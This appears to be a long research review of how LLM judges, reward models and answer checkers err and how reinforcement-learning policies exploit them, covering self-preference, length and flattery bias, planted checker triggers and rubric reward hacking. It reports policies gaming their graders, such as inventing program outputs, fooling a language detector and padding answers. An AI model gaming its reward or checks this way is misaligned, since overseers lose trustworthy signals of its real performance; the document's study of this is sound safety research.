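Self-preference is hard to measure, since a judge may rate its own family's answers highly because they are better. The study by Awuni and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families, and no judge saw answers it had written itself. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average score of 0.620 and other answers 0.460, which looks like a large bias. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and other answers 0.501, which looks like no bias.

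But the other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 0.544, and Yi poorly, at 0.421. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers gives both families the same lift, 0.076. Across all four judges, the average lift was 6.7 percentage points, and it didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs.

One explanation is familiarity: a judge may favour text whose tokens it would itself have predicted. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability on average, and adjusting for that cut the family effect by 61 per cent. They treat this as a description, not proof of a cause. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that equals 1 when a judge treats its own answers and others'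 alike. Among the answers that judges found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, so a rubric doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's preferences correlated only weakly with how predictable it found each answer, and it leaned towards English over Chinese even when the two were equally predictable.

The most sceptical result on self-preference comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where the bias disappeared in blind evaluation after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity. The judges rated selections they had made, which lack the stylistic cues of a model's own writing. Scores shifted when the researchers told judges which items were theirs. Self-preference also varies by model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT judges and Claude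 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

A judge's flat bonus for answers from its own model family matters less in training than on a leaderboard, because every answer in a GRPO group comes from one policy and gets the same bonus. Any extra credit for the answers that sound most like the judge still affects training. Fein and colleagues measured something close to this by correlating rewards with how typical each answer was of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular models.

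A panel of judges from different model families would cancel the errors they don't share. Awuni and colleagues' panel matched human consensus on 57.1 per cent of items, against 42.1 per cent for always guessing the most common verdict. They cite Kohli (2026) on correlated errors, which make a panel less diverse than its membership suggests. Soumik found a strong preference for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) in judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a vote among them would preserve this shared bias.

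### Wrong answers that look right

The maths test uses problems meant for schoolchildren and gives the reward models no answer key. The four newer models scored the wrong answer higher than the right one in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, even when the two answers were matched in length.

Tone can make reward models less accurate. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. On a multiple-choice version of the maths problems, reward models then scored a blunt wrong answer above the hedged right one in 53 to 75 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Across four benchmarks, hedging reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average. A policy trained on such a model would get more reward for sounding sure, whether or not it was right.

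Judges can also mistake detail for correctness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) covers judges that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 per cent of pairs, and judges picked the right answer more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

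A judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether another answer matches it, instead of working out which answer is right. Its errors should therefore resemble those of a rule-based checker.

### Format and flattery

On pairs with the same content, Soumik measured a markdown preference of +0.40 to +0.76 in four of the five judges and +0.10 in the fifth, GPT-4o. Among those four, the preference was slightly smaller than the length bias in Llama 3.3 70B and much larger in the other three. Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, while the four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. This suggests the judges were in error. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues, using three raters and 100 pairs, found that people liked lists nearly as much as reward models did, and that the two disagreed in only about 15 per cent of cases. Format is therefore a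 weaker example of judge error than padding or vagueness.

The bias towards flattery is clearer. The chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model had ranked the answers correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

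### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. Before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. They averaged these lists over padded correct answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, $\mathbf{p}$, is a direction that stands for length. They then deleted that direction from every answer, a step they call nulling:

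$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Nulling mostly worked for length. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, and its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, because it had no other cue to use once the length cue was removed. Nulling also removed nearly all of the average penalty for hedging. But when the newer models could identify the right answer, they then scored the direct version above the hedged one in only 56 to 77 per cent of cases, down from nearly all cases before nulling.

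The method worked poorly on flattery, because deleting a direction for agreement made the models less likely to back users who were right as well as users who were wrong. The closest thing to a training test was to generate 64 answers to each maths problem and keep the one with the highest reward. In that test, deleting the direction for length raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, a much smaller gain than the paired tests would suggest.

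Retraining on corrective examples also gave mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent.

### Answer keys and test suites

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, sampled answers to the same 80 maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. They compared an exact-match checker with a more careful one that allows for different ways of writing a number. These are the shares of correct answers that exact matching rejected:

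| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The checker never accepted a wrong answer. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's rejected Japanese answers (307 of 308) had the number in angle brackets, and the checker would have accepted about 95 per cent of them if it had ignored non-numeric characters. With no false positives, Youden's $J$ is one minus the rejection rate for correct answers, which gives 0.36 for this model's Japanese answers and 0.88 for its English ones. If the errors were random, learning from the Japanese problems would be less than half as fast as learning from the English ones.

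These errors aren't random, because they depend on the brackets. The policy can learn to drop the brackets, but only from groups where some answers already lack them. Zhou and colleagues consider wrongful rejection more harmful than wrongful acceptance, but Rad and colleagues found the opposite in experiments with random flips. In this case, when a prompt simply asked for a bare number, the gap in rejection rates between languages almost disappeared.

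Test suites for code are more prone to accepting wrong programs. A suite runs a program on a finite list of inputs, and a wrong program passes if it handles those correctly. A bug that affects 5 per cent of inputs escapes 20 random tests about 36 per cent of the time, and 100 random tests about 0.6 per cent of the time. Adding tests helps catch accidental bugs like this, but a program that stores the expected outputs and returns them passes any number of tests.

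### Fixed answers and a moving policy

Before sampling any model, Zhou and colleagues ran the exact-match checker on a fixed set of synthetic answers, with the same formatting variants in each language. It made errors on 70.6 per cent of the English answers, 71.4 per cent of the Japanese and 70.6 per cent of the Chinese, so it seemed inaccurate to about the same degree in all three languages. The 57-point gap between Japanese and Chinese appeared only with Qwen3-8B's own answers, because the model had a formatting habit that the synthetic answers did not include.

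Training creates such habits. Even if the judge stays the same, its accuracy changes with the mix of answers it sees, as the image-question results show. If a judge is right 66 per cent of the time when the more informative answer is wrong in 32 per cent of pairs, and 53 per cent of the time when that answer is wrong in half of them, it must be right in about 89 per cent of pairs where the more informative answer is correct and 17 per cent of pairs where it is wrong. If a policy then learns to write detailed wrong answers, so that the more informative answer is wrong in 70 per cent of pairs, the judge will be right 39 per cent of the time, while its score on the original test set stays at 66 per cent.

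## Training runs with errors planted in the checker

Audits can show that a judge makes mistakes, but in an ordinary training run nobody knows what the policy would have learned without those mistakes. Some researchers therefore use a task that a program can check perfectly. They corrupt the checker in a chosen way, train a policy on the corrupted scores, and grade the trained policy with the original checker. They then compare it with a policy trained on clean scores to measure how much damage the corruption did.

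### Random flips

The simplest way to corrupt a checker is to reverse its verdicts at random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this to whole maths questions, so that every right answer to an affected question failed and every wrong one passed. Gupta and Joshi report that, with 40 per cent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. With 50 per cent reversed, it learned nothing, as theory predicts when Youden's $J$ is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where $J$ is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower training.

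Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and reversed all the test results for a random share of groups. Clean training reached an average reward of 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. Reversing up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the reward by less than one point, reversing 30 per cent lowered it by two, and reversing 40 per cent lowered it substantially. The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because at 20 per cent noise the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

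Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion using wrong answer keys rather than flipped verdicts. An earlier study by Shao and colleagues had built such keys from a model's own wrong answers and reported a loss of less than five points on MATH-500. When Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys, they found 16.4 per cent unusable, mostly because the "wrong" answer was a correct one in another form. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points below the model trained on clean keys on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points below it on two sets of competition problems. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm, but they found no harmless level. With 10 per cent wrong keys, the average score across the benchmarks fell by 1.5 points.

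They also tested errors that people had made. In BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they corrected 372 of 600 sampled training examples. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study flipped. When noise reverses the scores of a whole group, GRPO computes exactly the opposite advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage of an answer is

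$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

With 20 per cent noise in the checker, the policy's update is 60 per cent as large as it would be without noise, and it points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues use this argument to explain their results, but note that the usual limits on update size can break this scaling.

Flipping the scores of single answers does more damage than flipping the scores of whole groups together. At 10 per cent noise, the best reward of Qwen3 8B fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with whole groups flipped, to 0.864 with single answers flipped and to 0.854 with single test results flipped. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting, though GLM4 9B showed the same pattern.

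Problems that the policy has already solved show one reason for the difference. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Flipping every score in the group gives eight zeros, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. If each score flips separately with probability 0.1, at least one flips 57 per cent of the time. If exactly one flips, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65. These false penalties fall on all answers alike, so they average out, but they make training much noisier. A judge's mistakes usually resemble flips of single answers more than flips of whole groups, so the most reassuring figures come from an error pattern that few judges produce.

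A wrong answer key rewards one particular wrong answer and rejects everything else, including the correct answer. Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from mistakes the untrained model had made, so the policy easily found the rewarded answers. It earned 149 per cent more reward on the wrong keys than on the clean ones, and its choices became more predictable as it settled on answers it already favoured. It didn't collapse, though, and ended close to a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. This is likely because each wrong key belongs to one question. Learning that a particular sum "equals" 12 doesn't help the policy with the next sum, so the only lesson that carries over is to box the answer.

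Random whole numbers as keys were far worse, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained self.

Training settings also matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 20 per cent of right ones, and trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their uncorrected runs fell short of clean training, as the theory predicts with such a penalty. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a similar penalty and no clipping, the usual cap on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring the cap recovered about six points.

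The choice of model and benchmark can make noisy rewards look harmless too. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points on correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given 60 per cent of their text. Lv and colleagues' best result also comes from a Qwen model tested on MATH-500, so it may overstate how much noise training can tolerate.

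The studies suggest that independent flips at moderate rates lower scores by a few points if training runs long enough and the model is not fragile. They provide little evidence about errors that follow a pattern. Cai and colleagues tested one such pattern on a small Qwen model. Their checker accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers regardless of format, but it rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. $J$ was positive in both cases, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the simple theory predicts improvement, but the average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3 per cent before training to 17.6 per cent after it.

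Real judges' errors can also do more harm than random errors. When Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict the test results instead of running the tests, a 30-billion-parameter judge lowered the trained model's score by about three points and a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it by about twenty. These are single runs, and the two judges differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make.

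### Planting errors that depend on the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied patterned errors in a checker's verdicts. They chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can generate as many as needed and check them exactly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four answers each. The models' rewards came only from the corrupted verdicts, while the researchers tracked the true ones.

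After training, each model answered 500 new problems 16 times. The table gives the share of answers that were correct.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
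| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the true score lags behind clean training but ends up about as high. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below clean training. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to nearly zero. Random errors caused delays, though OLMo3-7B fits this label poorly, since it was still 13.5 points short of clean training after 500 steps when the checker rejected half its right answers.

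Rejecting right answers by a fixed rule also only delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid the rule. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classed as English. At first almost no correct answer passed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then learned the sums. But a policy can't always avoid the rule. If a checker rejects everything in one subject, the policy gets no useful signal there.

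Accepting wrong answers by a fixed rule was much worse. With the 10 per cent tolerance, nearly every answer, right or wrong, passed by about step 50. Learning then stopped because scores no longer differed within a group. The policy had learned to get close to the correct answer, and exact answers earned no extra reward.

### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" destroyed it

Both words guaranteed a pass, so the checker's verdicts alone can't explain the difference. The difference came from what the policy did along with writing each word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then worked through the sum as before. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote a program but had no way to run it, so it made up an output, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, and the policy unlearned arithmetic.

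Egashira and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain it. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would have received from the true checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average, and a negative value means that they tend to be worse. Take a group of eight answers, three of them correct, so that a correct answer has a true advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. If the trigger appears in two correct answers and one wrong one, $C(t)$ is +0.60. If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, $C(t)$ is −0.26.

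To test the idea, they collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers. They then trained a separate copy of OLMo3-7B for each of about 60 phrases, with the checker accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four examples show the range:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
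| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Training plateaued when the rewarded phrase was correlated with good answers, whether the phrase was common or rare, because learning to answer well also made it more frequent. When the phrase was correlated with bad answers, training either collapsed or was unharmed. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated the prompt, which contains those words, and never gave an answer. The policy rewarded for "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned the sums.

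Timing may explain that last pair. An answer with the trigger always passes, so using the trigger gives a large advantage when the policy gets one sum in five right and a small one when it gets nine in ten right. A rare trigger may not come up often enough before the policy has learned to get the sums right without it.

Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. But that product is about −0.008 for the harmless "let me verify" and −0.017 for the disastrous "reason step by", so a small difference in the product went with completely different outcomes. Computing it also requires a true checker, which developers lack when they turn to a judge.

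### A smaller error that does more harm

The total number of errors was a poor predictor of training results. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues changed the tolerant checker to accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range it accepted. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the original, but training on it gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

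Suppose the true sum is 1,000 and the checker accepts anything from 900 to 1,100. A policy that is unsure of the last digits does best by aiming at 1,000, so the reward still favors the correct answer. If the checker accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, a slight underestimate fails and a slight overestimate passes, so the safest target is somewhere above 1,000. The researchers suggest that this kind of one-sided pressure caused the worse outcome.

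The same problem applies to judges. A judge that is lenient on answers that are too long or too short mostly makes the reward less precise, whereas one that is lenient only on long answers trains the policy to write more. A developer who compared the two on a fixed set of answers could easily prefer the second because it makes fewer mistakes.

### Mixing in the true checker

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of the true checker could rescue training, switching between it and the corrupted checker at fixed intervals. When the true checker scored one step in ten, runs that had previously reached a plateau recovered most of the lost performance and looked like delayed runs. In the collapsing case, using the true checker on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the true checker on every second step.

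Even when the true score recovered, the policy usually kept the trigger. It learned to write the trigger and solve the sum in the same answer. The corrupted checker then passed every answer, so the training steps that used it produced no advantages, and the policy learned only from the steps that used true rewards. An accuracy test would miss the habit that such a policy had learned from the checker's mistake. Fixed alternation is only one way to combine true and judged rewards.

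### Triggers that work only some of the time

A judge's bias usually makes a pass somewhat more likely rather than guaranteeing it, so the ETH team repeated some runs with triggers that worked only part of the time. When "python" triggered a false pass 80 per cent of the time, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. The plateaus caused by "Certainly" and by the tolerance also became milder as false passes became less frequent. These results are somewhat reassuring about weak biases, but on a harder task, where honest answers pass less often, the policy would gain more from exploiting the same weak bias.

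Biases that were hard for the policy to exploit also did less harm. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, most runs were only delayed. The harm was greater when the range was wide or was around 300 tokens, about the length answers reached under clean training. The policy could exploit these ranges because its answers were moving toward those lengths anyway.

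The effect of an error also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. With the "Certainly" error, it plateaued lower than the base models did. It collapsed at every tolerance except the narrowest, probably because it could already produce nearly correct sums and so could satisfy a checker that accepted them without improving.

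### One bit carries the error

Every reward in the ETH experiments was a single pass or fail, the least detailed feedback a checker can give. Policies still learned from it to write Chinese, recite the prompt or make up the output of programs. A policy can therefore learn a checker's systematic errors without scores, rubrics or written critiques, as long as it can produce a feature that the checker consistently rewards.

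Pass-or-fail feedback may have made the plateaus worse. A pass is the highest reward available, so once "Certainly" was enough to get one, a right answer couldn't raise the reward further. If a judge marking out of ten added two marks for the word, a right answer with "Certainly" would still score higher than a wrong one with it, so training would continue to reward getting the sums right. The experiments used only pass-or-fail rewards, so they don't test this. A graded judge could also have biases that a pass-or-fail check can't express.

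### How far the results carry

The main results held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, with one small exception. They also held for OLMo3-32B, which the team had the resources to train for only 250 steps. But the task was arithmetic, most of the models were small, and the researchers chose the errors by hand. Real checkers may have several faults at once, and some may depend on the question as well as the answer. Combining faults gave unpredictable results even in these experiments. One checker rejected answers in English and accepted answers containing "Certainly", with rejection taking priority when both rules applied. Under this checker, Qwen switched to Chinese, rarely wrote "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

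The wider literature has similar gaps. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models larger than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. The review does include one experiment closer to the use of AI judges, in which researchers planted eight biases in judges and trained policies on their scores. The policies learned to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to find those less related to the task.

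## Policies trained on one judge and re-graded by stronger ones

The planted-error experiments relied on a program that could check every answer. Without such a program, researchers usually train the policy on a weaker judge, have a stronger judge grade the same answers, and compare the two scores during training. If the weaker judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores stall, the policy is gaining points for changes that the stronger judge does not credit.

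By the earlier score equation, the gap between the two scores for an answer $y$ is

$$r_{\text{train}}(y) - r_{\text{ref}}(y) = B_{\text{train}}(y) - B_{\text{ref}}(y) + \text{noise}$$

True quality cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from the other's, so the gap can be measured without an answer key. Any bias the two judges share also cancels. If both give markdown higher scores, a policy that learns to fill its answers with bullet points creates no gap. Part of a large gap may also come from the reference judge's errors.

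Some studies don't use a second judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* tracked its policy on prompts held out from training, but the same judge graded the responses, and the paper acknowledges that it has no measurements from other judges. Held-out prompts can show whether the gains are limited to the training questions, but they can't expose a bias in the judge, which affects those grades too.

### Gao's curve

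The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the real result gets worse. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, stood in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

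They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone by about 2.7 times that distance. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed about the same.

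Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the formula passed.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, because random noise in the proxy would only slow the rise. They give the example of a proxy that learns "longer is better" from data in which that was true, then keeps applying the rule to answers of any length.

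A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy. A penalty on KL divergence acted like early stopping, keeping the policy at a shorter distance without raising the gold score available there. This fits the result of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose unpenalised policy ended far below its starting point while the penalised ones ended slightly above it.

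Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models as judges, and its policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings come from separate contests, so only their directions are comparable. The paper doesn't claim to explain the decline or that people would notice it. The judge in that run had received its own training. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy's gold rating peaked lower, at 542, but by step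 460 it was higher than that of the policy trained with the other judge.

How much pressure a reward model can stand also depends on how much preference data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain grows roughly as

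$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation buys nothing and risks a decline. The logarithm makes data a weak remedy. Leaving aside how well comparisons carry over between prompts, going from 30,000 to 300,000 of them raises the ceiling by only about 11 per cent.

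All these gold scores come from models. Gao and colleagues' gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, and they mention the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real use.

### How much of the gain was length

A rising reward doesn't show which change in the policy's answers caused it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested whether longer answers explained the rise. They trained Llama-7B models against learned reward models on three sets of preference data, WebGPT (long answers to questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue, with preferences generated by a model). Then they grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared rewards within each bin, where a gain can't come from a shift to longer answers.

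| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length. It did about as well as the learned reward models in all three settings.

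The OpenAI models that simulated human raters for these win rates may themselves favor longer answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples did much worse than length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD, even though it produced longer answers. Length-only training without a KL penalty also did worse on both. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents padding by repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing things in more detail. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful.

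More worryingly, training amplified the preference data's slight lean towards longer answers, and the WebGPT policy's answers more than doubled in length. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards and leaving long answers out of the updates. Some of these runs failed to train, and the others still produced longer answers than the starting model.

Not all newer policies write longer answers after training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, averaged 668 tokens before reinforcement learning and 434 to 440 after training with rule-based checkers. After training with a reward model, they averaged 400 tokens when the training prompts were maths and 729 when they were chat. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions. Their answers reached 1.34 to 1.53 times the length of the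 reference instructions, and an extra reward for matching the reference length brought the ratio back to about 1.0.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, reports the largest increase in answer length. On professional questions in law and finance, answers grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, whichever judge was used in training. The runs had no effective KL penalty, and the paper cautions that its data can't separate useful elaboration from padding. One small policy's answers to health questions instead shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps.

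### Two judges, one rubric

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, applied the re-grading design to rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

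where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. Unlike the standard formula, this one awards points for avoiding a fault. In the training rubrics every weight was positive, so the reward was simply the weighted share of criteria met.

The runs in each field differed only in the training judge, either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between training reward and reference reward comes from the judges, not the criteria.

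To measure exploitation, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and identified the criteria that the training judge newly credited at the later one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of those new credits that all three panel models reject. For example, if the judge credits five new criteria between steps 100 and 125 and the whole panel rejects three of them, the rate is 60 per cent when the weights are equal.

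| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with human experts (F1), medicine | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Agreement with human experts (F1), science | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

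F1 is a score out of 100 that here averages performance on the criteria experts passed and those they failed. The two judges' F1 scores on fixed answers differ by only four to six points, but the difference was much larger in training. The cheap judge's reward climbed steeply, while the panel's score for the same medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the policy had newly "learned" to do. The test on fixed answers understated the harm, as such tests also did for the answer checkers and the image judges.

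The level of the exploitation rate is hard to interpret, because a judge that gives inconsistent answers on a borderline criterion produces a new credit each time its answer changes to yes. The rise could also be partly arithmetic, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's mistakes make up more of the new credits. I would rely more on the contrast between judges. The medical policy trained on the strong judge also stopped improving on an outside benchmark after about step 300, but its exploitation rate didn't climb.

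That benchmark was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Both policies started at 0.214. The one trained on the cheap judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper's text gives a quarter, but its scores don't support that. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, the policy trained on the cheap judge still ended better than it started, with roughly 60 per cent of the other policy's gain.

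Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the cheap judge also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

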